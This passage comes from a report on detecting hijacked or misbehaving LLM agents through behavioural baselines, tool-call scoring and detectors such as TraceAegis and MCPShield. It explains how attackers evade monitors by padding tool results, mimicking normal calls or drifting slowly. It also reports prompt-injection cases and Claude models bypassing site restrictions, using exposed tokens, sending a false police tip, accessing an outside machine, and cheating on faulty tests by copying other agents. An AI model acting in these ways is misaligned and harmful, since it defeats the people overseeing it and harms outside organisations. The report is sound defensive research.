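The content of a tool call can be more useful for detecting attacks than its outward form. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 4,402 sessions of MCP tool calls, most of them attacked, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On tasks absent from the training data, classifiers using tool names, hashes of the arguments and response lengths scored only 0.64, while those using the text of the arguments and responses scored 0.89. When the training and test sessions shared tasks, the score without the text rose to 0.90, because the classifier had partly learned to recognise the tasks. The result for text may also be too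 high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones came from eight, so the classifier could have picked up differences between the models.

If sensitive text in the log is replaced with codes, the monitor can't tell from the codes that an instruction or a payment reference has changed in meaning.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compared other kinds of features on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces. Ten general features, such as the length of the trace and the share of calls that change something, gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the number of calls to each tool raised this to 0.88, and a small neural network that also used the order of the calls reached 0.94. But when Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, the general features stayed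 at 0.83 while the network fell to 0.67. Hiding some tool names during training raised the network's score on this test to 0.79. A company that connects its agents to a new tool server should therefore expect the parts of its monitor that rely on tool names to become less reliable for a while.

Some features are easy for an attacker to change. The AgentDrift detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results, and the attacker writes part of those results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text in each trace, the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that used tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the network. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have redirected an agent. Both they and Zavrak trained their detectors on examples of attacks. Their results show which features help distinguish attacks from normal traces,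 but a baseline that learns only from normal traces may do worse.

### How much history to use

Sharif recommends keeping one baseline for the last 24 hours and another for the last 90 days, and requires the software to compare new behaviour with both. Suppose instance 17 goes from 4 reads an hour to 12 and nobody reacts. A day later its 24-hour average is 12, so the extra reads look normal, but its 90-day average has risen only to about 4.1. AEBA treats a large gap between the two baselines as a warning in itself, which also helps against an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly.

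The 90-day baseline adapts slowly to legitimate changes. If the company doubled the instance's workload to 8 reads an hour, a month later the 90-day average would still be only 5.3. The 24-hour baseline adapts faster, but on a Monday it reflects mostly Sunday's lower activity. Ninety days include about 13 Mondays and usually three month-ends, which is enough data to set separate baselines for the busiest days.

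AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent before relying on the baseline. It suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones. For a finance team's agent, a two-week baseline could easily miss month-end activity.

### Scoring a trace by hand

With a baseline in place, the company can calculate how surprising each call is:

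surprise = −log₂ *P*(call | baseline)

*P* is the probability of the call under the baseline, and the result is in bits. A call with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit. Adding the surprises of successive calls gives the surprise of the whole trace, because the probability of the trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Suppose the probability of each call depends only on the call before it. This is a Markov chain, which Forrest and colleagues suggested as a possible improvement on their own record. To prepare a summary, the invoice tracker always begins by reading the invoices. It then converts the foreign amounts and sends the summary. The company's past traces give these probabilities:

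| Previous call | Next call | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Convert | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Read | Read again | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| Read | Send | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| Convert | Convert another amount | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Convert | Send | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Convert | Read again | 0.01 | 6.64 |

A normal trace with two conversions is read, convert, convert, send. The first read is certain, so its surprise is zero, and the total is 0.06 + 1.00 + 1.03, or about 2.1 bits. The poisoned currency converter makes instance 17 read the invoices again before each conversion. The trace is then read, read, convert, read, convert, send, with a total of 5.64 + 0.06 + 6.64 + 0.06 + 1.03, or about 13.4 bits. The baseline gives the normal trace a probability of about 1 in 4 and the redirected trace about 1 in 11,000.

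The company can thus detect the attack from the order of the calls in a single summary. The number of reads in one session was too close to normal to stand out. If the attacker had disguised the extra reads as separate summaries, each followed by the usual conversions, the order would be less useful and the company would have to rely on the count.

This trace has a probability of 1 in 11,000, but normal traces could score this high more often than that, because many other odd sequences could reach the same score. To choose a threshold for alerts, the company should score normal traces that it didn't use to build the baseline and check how often they exceed each candidate threshold.

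Long traces also accumulate more surprise than short ones. The company can correct for this by averaging over calls, but an average can hide one strange call. If 99 calls average 0.6 bits and one call has 6.64 bits, the overall average rises only to 0.66 bits. It is safer to report the most surprising call as well.

A call that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. The usual solution is to add one imaginary observation of every possible call. With ten tools and 990 recorded calls, a new call then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is about 10 bits of surprise. With only 90 recorded calls, the probability is 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits. The same new call therefore raises a weaker alarm when the company has less data about the agent.

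AEBA instead uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines event rate, event type, choice of tool and agreement with the peer group. Each company sets its own weights. Sharif defines 1 as the largest deviation during the baseline period. An event far outside the baseline therefore can't score higher than the most unusual baseline event, whereas surprise has no upper limit.

### Starting with the peer group's history

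A new instance has no history, and one that runs for ten minutes will never have much. The monitor can start with the behaviour of the instance's peer group as the baseline and give the instance's own record more weight as that record grows.

For a count such as reads per hour, statisticians often use a Gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each average rate is before any data arrive. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, have the same effect as having already seen *a* reads in *b* hours. After the instance makes *k* reads in *t* hours, the estimate of its average rate is

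(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, the starting estimate is 8/2, or 4 reads an hour, the same as the peer average. If a new instance makes 12 reads in its first hour, the estimate rises to (8 + 12) / (2 + 1) = 20/3, or about 6.7. The peer average then accounts for two thirds of the weight in the estimate. After 18 hours, the instance's own record would account for 90%.

The monitor has to score the first hour before using it to update the baseline. The existing baseline predicts about 4 reads, and allowing for uncertainty about the new instance, a count of 12 or more should occur in about one first hour in 135. If the monitor updated the baseline first, the suspicious hour would raise the prediction to 6.7 reads and the chance of 12 or more to about 1 in 16. The same problem arises more slowly if the instance makes 12 reads again in its second hour, because the first hour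 is by then part of the baseline. The monitor should therefore leave any hour that raised an alert out of the baseline until somebody has explained it.

The parameters also reflect how similar the peers are. Values of 8 and 2 mean that the average rates of different instances vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 reads an hour. If the 50 instances were almost identical, the company could use 80 and 20, which have the same mean but carry ten times the weight. Twelve reads in the first hour would then raise the estimate only to about 4.4.

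A peer group works best when its members share a version, a tool list and a similar workload. An instance that handles the company's largest customer may look abnormal beside 49 that handle small ones. Sharif requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members, so a compromised agent can't claim to belong to a group with looser standards.

### TraceAegis: order and meaning

The Markov chain above uses only the previous call as context and ignores the arguments. TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' system for reading traces at a gateway, checks longer sequences and whether each action makes sense in its circumstances. For their clinic agent, it works as follows.

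1. TraceAegis recovers a hierarchy of tools from normal traces. It gives each tool a level according to the earliest position at which the tool appears, then adjusts the levels until they fit every trace. The clinic agent looks up symptom keywords (level 1), asks which departments to recommend (level 2) and fetches a checklist from each department (level 3). Some traces visit orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so the two departments share a level and their order doesn't matter.
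2. It splits each trace into small units. A trace that visits both departments becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules for units with the same tools, which might extend this one to knee or arm pain.
4. When a new trace arrives, a structural check looks for units that have never occurred before. If the agent fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms, TraceAegis flags the trace.
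5. If the trace passes, a semantic check uses a language model to compare its details with the rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail here, even though the order of calls is familiar.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contained a new sequence of calls, and the other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

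With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 score of about 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its introduction swaps them.) DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 and 0.84 when it judged the traces without TraceAegis. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis scored only 0.81 and 0.74.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated that about half of the test traces were abnormal. Given that share, the DeepSeek-V3 scores imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal clinic traces and 21 of 300 normal purchasing traces. The test may have been easier than real work, because a detector could have caught some abnormal traces by length alone. Normal clinic traces averaged 4.7 calls, while the two kinds of abnormal trace averaged 3.4 and 6.6.

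Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed to the clinic result. Without the hierarchy, the F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. The language model had mixed up visits to several departments in one rule. Removing the behavioural rules lowered the scores much less, to 0.908 and 0.892 respectively.

A single healthy trace can remove an ordering rule from the hierarchy. Suppose an invoice trace contains a second read after a currency conversion because the first result was incomplete. Under its published algorithm, TraceAegis would move the two tools to the same level and accept them in either order from then on. Instance 17's extra reads could then pass the structural check. In the Markov chain, the same trace would only slightly lower the surprise score for that step.

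Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for code vulnerabilities. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the result in a running system and writes a report. The company's attack team hid instructions in a configuration file the agent would read. In some runs these made the agent write its report before the check, and in others they replaced a code link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 anomalies (94.3%). It also found 14 plainly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. The attacks ran in a sandbox, and Liu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

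A TraceAegis alert identifies the unit or condition that failed, which gives an analyst a starting point for finding the cause. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats finding the cause as a separate problem from detecting the departure.

### ChainWatch: looking for the shape of an attack

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes comparing each session with a model of how attacks develop, which requires no history of the agent. The system would sit between the agent and its tool servers and assign every call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration (sending data out).

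For each call, ChainWatch would first calculate 20 numbers describing the type of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the movement of data between servers, the timing and any warning signs in the output, such as embedded instructions or a changed description hash. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of hidden states from observable evidence, would then use these numbers to estimate the stage of an attack. It would combine how well each stage explains the current call with how likely that stage is to follow the previous one.

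Five rules would then examine the last ten calls. Three would warn a person if reconnaissance is followed directly by access to sensitive data, if sensitive data is in use across several servers, or if there is a jump of two or more stages. The other two would block the pending call if a network call carries data read within the previous five calls, or if settings change late in an attack.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a banking agent to steal money. The agent checks the balance, which ChainWatch would label as reconnaissance, and lists the payees, which it would label as trust building. The agent then adds the attacker as a payee. This would count as escalation, two stages further on, and would trigger the fourth rule. The transfer itself would count as exfiltration, and the third rule would block it.

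But a finance agent that pays a new supplier might make the same four calls. A baseline would show how often this agent adds payees and how much it normally sends them, whereas ChainWatch has no record of the agent's usual work. Its hidden Markov model has no state for ordinary activity, so it assigns every harmless call to some stage of an attack. The invoice tracker also reads financial data and sends it on whenever it prepares a summary, which resembles the pattern in the third rule. Instance 17's extra reads would hardly change that pattern.

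ChainWatch's accuracy is not yet known because Narayan and colleagues have designed it but not built it. They traced five published attacks through the design by hand, using illustrative feature values, and have not estimated the model's probabilities from data. In one of the five, only the fourth rule fires, which should produce a warning under the design, but the example ends in a critical alert. Narayan and colleagues expect that the second rule in particular could raise false alarms in companies whose normal work spans several services.

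### A baseline for the tool server

In the postmark-mcp case, the agent's calls stayed the same while the server began copying emails to an attacker. Comparing the server's behaviour with a baseline might have revealed the change, but comparing the agent's would not have. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that includes a baseline of server behaviour.

MCPShield first sends a new server some invented requests and has a language model judge whether the server behaves as described. It then runs the server in a restricted environment that blocks access to files and network addresses outside an approved list and records what the server does. Finally, it builds a baseline by summarising the server's early calls, including their effects and outputs. After every set number of further calls, a language model compares a recent group with the early ones, and MCPShield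 rejects the server if the difference is large enough. Users can also share signs of malicious behaviour with each other.

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with six language models and 76 malicious servers. MCPShield raised the average share of attacks that failed from 10.05% to 95.30%, but the baseline contributed only part of this. Against servers that changed after approval, the baseline stopped between 1.4% and 26.7% of the attacks, depending on the model, after the earlier stages had missed them. It added nothing in the other five groups of attacks, often because the earlier stages had already stopped nearly all of them.

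The complete system also rejected harmless servers, at rates ranging from 2.4% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge to 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. A company that connected 20 harmless servers could therefore lose none with the first model or about six with the second.

Even a server baseline can miss an attack if it leaves out the relevant details. A record of network addresses alone would probably have shown postmark-mcp making its usual connection to Postmark. The blind-copy address was detectable only in the content of the outgoing request. MCPShield's approach also requires the company to run the server itself, because a remote server's result doesn't show what else the server did.

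### Evidence from live traffic

None of these studies reports how many false alarms its monitor raised on a company's ordinary live traffic. The company trial of TraceAegis came closest, but it counted only the attacks the team had planted. Research on ordinary programs got further. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour by tracing programs both in a live user environment and in artificial tests.

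Benchmark results may be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a company's own agents. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that six, including the one for TraceAegis, included no test on data from a second source. When they applied the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark, the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs. Much of the highest score came from a flaw in AgentDojo, where five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones.

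One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action serves that request. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, although Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo before and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. AlignmentCheck needs the user's request, which a gateway usually doesn't record, so the invoice company would have to add it to the log.

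Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. The invoice company could run its monitor for a month without acting on the alerts, and have an analyst review them. It could also plant a few harmless imitations of an attack, such as a test converter that requests extra reads of fake invoices, to see whether the monitor catches them.

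## False alarms, legitimate change and attacks that stay within the baseline

A month's trial would show the invoice company how often its monitor flags normal runs. Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low can make the alerts almost worthless, because nearly all runs are normal.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and an attacker has compromised one of them. A monitor that catches 95% of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will probably catch the attack, but it will also flag about 100 normal runs. An analyst who opens an alert at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the attack. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the false alarms take up about 17 hours of work a day.

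Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

share of real alerts = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all runs that are compromised), *r* is the share of compromised runs the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of normal runs it wrongly flags. In the example, *br* is 0.000095 and (1 − *b*)*f* is about 0.01, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about 105 to 1. Catching every compromised run would only reduce the ratio to about 100 to 1. For half the alerts to be real, *br* and (1 − *b*)*f* must be equal, so *f* has to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 normal runs.

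Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a monitor that caught all 20 of those records could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 normal ones. (The paper misprints the two-thirds share as 0.66%.) Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-alarm rate that low and still catch half the intrusions. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would have stopped paying attention to them.

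Published detectors for AI agents have much higher false-alarm rates than either calculation allows. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that judges each step of a coding agent's work before the agent carries it out. The model caught 95.4% of harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. It doesn't use a behavioural baseline, but the same arithmetic applies. The table applies the formula to this result and to two detectors described earlier, again assuming 10,000 runs a day, one of them compromised.

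| Detector | Compromised runs caught | Normal runs flagged | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96.3% | about 3.3% | about 330 | 0.3% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | about 560 | 0.2% |
| Zavrak's highest-scoring classifier | 92.7% | 7.1% | about 710 | 0.1% |

Some monitors raise far more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a set of formal monitors, which check recorded traces against precise rules. They caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which would mean over 2,900 false alarms a day.

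Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of their judge's alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful. They call this assumption conservative because agents fail more often than that in other benchmarks. But those benchmarks deliberately give agents risky or harmful tasks, so they don't show how often attackers compromise agents in ordinary use. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is also an assumption, and the rate would be far lower at a company that suffers one attack a year.

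The tests are also too small to show whether a detector could reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The 5.6% in *StepShield* comes from 6 false alarms in 108 harmless runs. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 normal runs with no false alarms. The invoice company has 4,800 sessions a day, so its own trial could collect that many in a week.

An alert can also come at the wrong moment. Felicia and colleagues tested a second detector that searches for 847 suspicious patterns in the agent's actions. It flagged 86.1% of harmful runs, but also 77.8% of harmless ones. In the harmful runs, its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Most of its apparent successes were false alarms in runs that later turned harmful. The language-model judge did much better. In 89% of the harmful runs it caught, it raised the alert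 within three steps of the first harmful action.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful if the company counts alerts for each instance. Suppose the 10,000 daily runs come from 50 instances, each making 200. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a healthy instance averages 2 alerts a day. If false alarms are independent, the company should see a healthy instance reach 10 alerts in a day less than once a year. A redirected instance would almost always reach 10, even if the monitor caught only a tenth of its runs. Counting alerts this way requires an identity that links each instance's runs, and it won't help if the attacker needs only one run. False alarms also tend to cluster. For example, the instance that serves the most unusual customer may produce odd-looking runs every day.

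The company can also apply the monitor to runs it already has reason to suspect. Suppose a tool description has changed without approval, and 5% of the runs that received the new text are compromised. With the original 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, about 83% of the alerts from these runs would be real, because the base rate is 500 times higher than before.

Requiring a second monitor to agree before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than it may seem to, because a harmless but unusual run, such as closing the year's accounts, will probably trigger both monitors. If two monitors each flagged 1% of normal runs independently, both would flag only 0.01% of them.

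### Why agents are harder to baseline

Agents are harder to baseline than employees or ordinary programs because they reach the same result in different ways, may run for only ten minutes, and can change their behaviour suddenly when the company switches models.

Varied routes are the easiest to deal with. If a patient needs five departments, the clinic agent can visit them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and a monitor that compared whole traces would need examples of all of them. In TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues split each trace into small units, so that five units cover all 120 orders. TraceAegis therefore ignores the order of the departments, and would miss an attack that changed only that order.

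Compromise is harder to detect in short-lived instances, even when a new instance starts with its peer group's baseline. A ten-minute run, like a single session, contains too few reads for a few extra ones to stand out. The company can improve detection by linking short-lived instances that share something, such as the schedule that started them, and counting their reads together. This works only if the same cause redirects all of them, as a poisoned tool description might.

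Sudden changes cause the most trouble, because a small edit to an agent's instructions can have a large effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat to pass it. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated under ordinary instructions, and 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A monitor would have been right to report this change, even though no attacker caused it.

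A company can use signed deployment events to separate approved changes from unexplained ones. In AEBA, Sharif requires software to record and sign every change to an agent's code, dependencies or model version. If behaviour changes abruptly without such an event beforehand, the monitor treats the change as suspicious.

Suppose the invoice company releases version 13 of its tracker. The release system signs an event that lists the new version, the model, the tools and the instances that will receive them. Soon afterwards, those instances start making 8 reads an hour instead of 4. The monitor finds the event, starts a separate baseline for version 13 and notifies the person responsible for the release. If instance 17 had doubled its reads while still running version 12, the monitor would have found no matching event and raised an alert.

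The person responsible still has to decide whether the release explains the new behaviour. If version 13 only changed the wording of the summaries, it shouldn't have doubled the reads. The signature shows who approved a change, but an approved release may contain a poisoned package. An attacker may also strike during the release, when the company doesn't yet know how the new version normally behaves.

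The company can reduce this risk by giving version 13 to five instances and leaving the other 45 on version 12 for a day. The difference between the two groups shows roughly what the release did, and any change among the 45 must have another cause. The company should also keep the key that signs deployment events away from the agents, especially coding agents that can release software, because a compromised one could otherwise approve its own changes.

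Deployment events can't cover changes that the company doesn't control. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, and the operator of a remote tool server can replace its code at any time. The company can partly address this by running a fixed set of test tasks every day with the same model and tools. If the results change when the company has released nothing, it knows to look outside its own systems. But a malicious server could behave normally during the tests.

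### Attacks that stay within the baseline

A monitor can compare an instance with its own past or with its peers. Attackers can defeat both comparisons, usually in different ways.

| Attack | Does the instance's past reveal it? | Do its peers reveal it? | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise before recording begins | No | Yes, if they are healthy | Check the tools first and review the baseline |
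| Slow change | Only if the record goes back far enough | Yes, if they are healthy | Keep a fixed reference |
| Harm that resembles normal work | No | No | Limit what the agent can do and check the outcome elsewhere |
| One tool server redirects the whole group | Yes, if the change is sudden | No | Introduce changes to a few instances first |

If the currency converter was already poisoned when the company began recording, 12 reads an hour would be normal for instance 17. Similarly, if a company first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16, its baseline for the server would have included the secret copies of emails from the first day. Sharif accepts that AEBA can't detect harmful behaviour that has always been within the baseline, and says that companies must also verify an agent's software and model before they deploy it. Someone who knows the agent's job should also review the baseline,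 because they could notice that an agent that sends four summaries an hour and reads the invoices once for each shouldn't need 12 reads.

Sharif relies on the difference between the 24-hour and 90-day baselines to detect slow change, but this difference shrinks as the attacker slows down. Suppose the attacker raises instance 17's rate evenly from 4 reads an hour to 12. If this takes 90 days, the last day's average is about 12 and the 90-day average is about 8, which is easy to notice. If it takes a year, the final 90-day average is about 11, and the remaining difference of one read could easily be chance or a busy day. A fixed record from the week when the company approved the agent would still show 4. But a growing business also processes more invoices each year, so the company has to compare the instance with its healthy peers or with the actual number of invoices.

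An attacker may also try to stay just below the threshold for an alert. Sharif recommends keeping thresholds secret from agents and varying them at random, so that the attacker can't work out exactly how much activity will go undetected. This makes testing the limit riskier, but an attacker who makes only one extra read an hour will probably stay below any threshold high enough that normal instances don't keep triggering it.

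The attacks that are hardest to detect use actions that already belong to the agent's job. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, adapted an existing attack so that it still worked but its sequence of system calls looked normal to pH, a monitor that used the system-call method of Forrest and colleagues. They assumed that the attacker knew how the monitor worked and could estimate its record of normal behaviour from other machines with the same software. Similar assumptions are reasonable for a widely used agent, since an attacker can often run a copy and watch it.

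An attacker who works through a poisoned tool description has less control than Wagner and Soto had. The model may not follow the instruction, or may carry out its steps in an unexpected order. An attacker who has stolen the agent's credentials can choose each call directly, which makes it easier to imitate the agent's normal behaviour.

Checking the content of each call makes imitation only somewhat harder. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector that read the text of arguments and results caught 86.9% of attacks that had altered both, but only 36.8% of the 57 attacks that had altered the arguments alone. Zavrak suggests that a single changed value, such as a different file path, may fall within normal variation. Little is known about how well monitors detect imitations spread over several calls. Narayan and colleagues could not test ChainWatch, partly because they found no benchmark with labelled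 sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack.

No baseline can detect harm that looks normal in every feature it records. Having to imitate normal work still limits some attackers. One extra read an hour gives an attacker 24 chances a day to copy data, whereas instance 17 gave 192. This limit helps little if a single read returns the whole customer list or if the attacker needs only one payment. A company therefore needs controls that work even when the agent's behaviour looks normal, such as a cap on payments or a phone call to the supplier before anyone accepts new bank details.

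Comparing an agent with its peers fails when they all use the same compromised tool server. Sharif describes the peer group as an independent reference that an attacker can't shift by poisoning one agent, but a shared server removes this independence. AEBA's peer comparison doesn't solve this, so the company has to compare the group's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

The company can keep the comparison useful by giving five instances a new tool list one day before the other 45. The gateway can hold back a new tool description by sending those 45 the old one. It can't hold back new code on a remote server, which may affect every instance at once. If the shared server was malicious before the company began recording, comparing an instance with its past behaviour or with its peers won't reveal the problem, and the company would need evidence from outside the group.

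### Compromise or misbehaviour?

Even when a monitor detects a real change, the deviation alone doesn't show whether an attacker caused it. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of abnormal agent runs, lists invalid tool arguments, endless loops and redundant actions among the common faults. Instance 17's extra reads could easily be mistaken for redundant actions.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its own models did things that a security team might blame on an intruder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the same server and used it to run commands and finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then used them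 to query the map's server directly. A detector whose baseline included no such actions would probably have flagged both. An analyst who saw only the trace might have started looking for a stolen credential or a poisoned tool.

Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. It therefore needs a different remedy from an attack. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. Revoking a key or disconnecting a tool server might have stopped one run, but the next would have started with the same tendency. Anthropic also says that its automatic tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped all the reported cases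 in testing. Since it already knew about those cases, the result doesn't show how well the tools would handle new ones.

Some misbehaviour hardly changes the trace. In the same set of incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, and it appeared to be making up example content. A monitor that counted tool calls would have recorded an agent filling in a form on a web page, much as its task required. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it.

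The affected organisation suffers the same harm whether or not an attacker is involved, so a company shouldn't wait to find the cause before responding. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents that involve their models.

Four earlier incidents were closer to a conventional break-in. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes one from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target during a hacking exercise. It tried eight times to leave the exercise, but couldn't. It then found an outside organisation's machine, used a password from a file to gain administrator access and collected more credentials. The exercise should have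 had no internet connection, but somebody had configured it wrongly. The model appears to have mistaken the machine for part of the exercise.

These incidents also show how low the base rate can be. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in its search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.01% of them would have raised about 48,000 false alarms.

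Misbehaviour can also spread between agents and so look like the work of a compromised tool server. Vaid found that 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

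Nobody had hijacked the agents that copied the cheat, and their instructions forbade cheating. But a peer-group baseline that kept updating during these rounds would gradually have classified cheating as normal. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in companies.

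How misbehaviour spreads can help an investigator find its cause. A poisoned tool description affects instances when they fetch the new tool list, even if they have no contact with one another. Copied behaviour should appear first in agents that have read a misbehaving agent's work. The investigator can tell the two apart only if the log identifies each instance and records what it read.

Restarting an instance may provide another clue to why its behaviour changed. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A restart may therefore remove much of a copied habit, but a poisoned tool description will still be there when the replacement requests its tools. The replacement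 may also copy the behaviour again if it can read the same shared record.

Blocking each bad action doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that could see the mostly rejected cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. If an investigator finds that agents are copying one another, the company should stop the agent that started it and remove the bad example from the shared record.

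The company can test its suspicions more directly by repeating the task in an isolated environment with fake invoices. It could run batch 412 twenty times with the old tool list and twenty times with the new one, keeping the model and instructions the same. If the extra reads appeared in 15 runs with the new list and none with the old, the new tool description would be the likely cause. If they appeared equally often with both, the company should look at the model, the instructions or the invoices themselves. It needs to use the tool lists and results stored at the time of the incident, because the operator of a malicious server may since have restored the harmless version.

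## How many agents run without security oversight

Rerunning batch 412 with its original tool list works only if the company knew the agent existed and kept its records. Many companies apparently don't meet these conditions, but nobody has a reliable count of the agents involved. The most widely repeated figure comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents. Gravitee (2026) announced on February 4 that large firms in the US and UK had deployed 3 million agents, and that 47% were "not actively monitored and not secured". Other accounts of the same survey put the unmonitored share at 53%.

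### 47% or 53%?

The polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people for Gravitee in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. Gravitee's March press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), describes them as technology chiefs, vice presidents of engineering and heads of platform or API management at firms with at least 250 employees. VentureBeat gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners, and Gravitee's press releases don't explain the difference or give the wording of the question. A firm that logs its agents' calls but never looks at the log might have counted those agents as monitored or as unmonitored.

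Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'*, reports that firms monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents, leaving more than half without oversight. This is the opposite of what the February press release reports. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) also puts the monitored share at 47.1%, and CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the unmonitored share at 53%.

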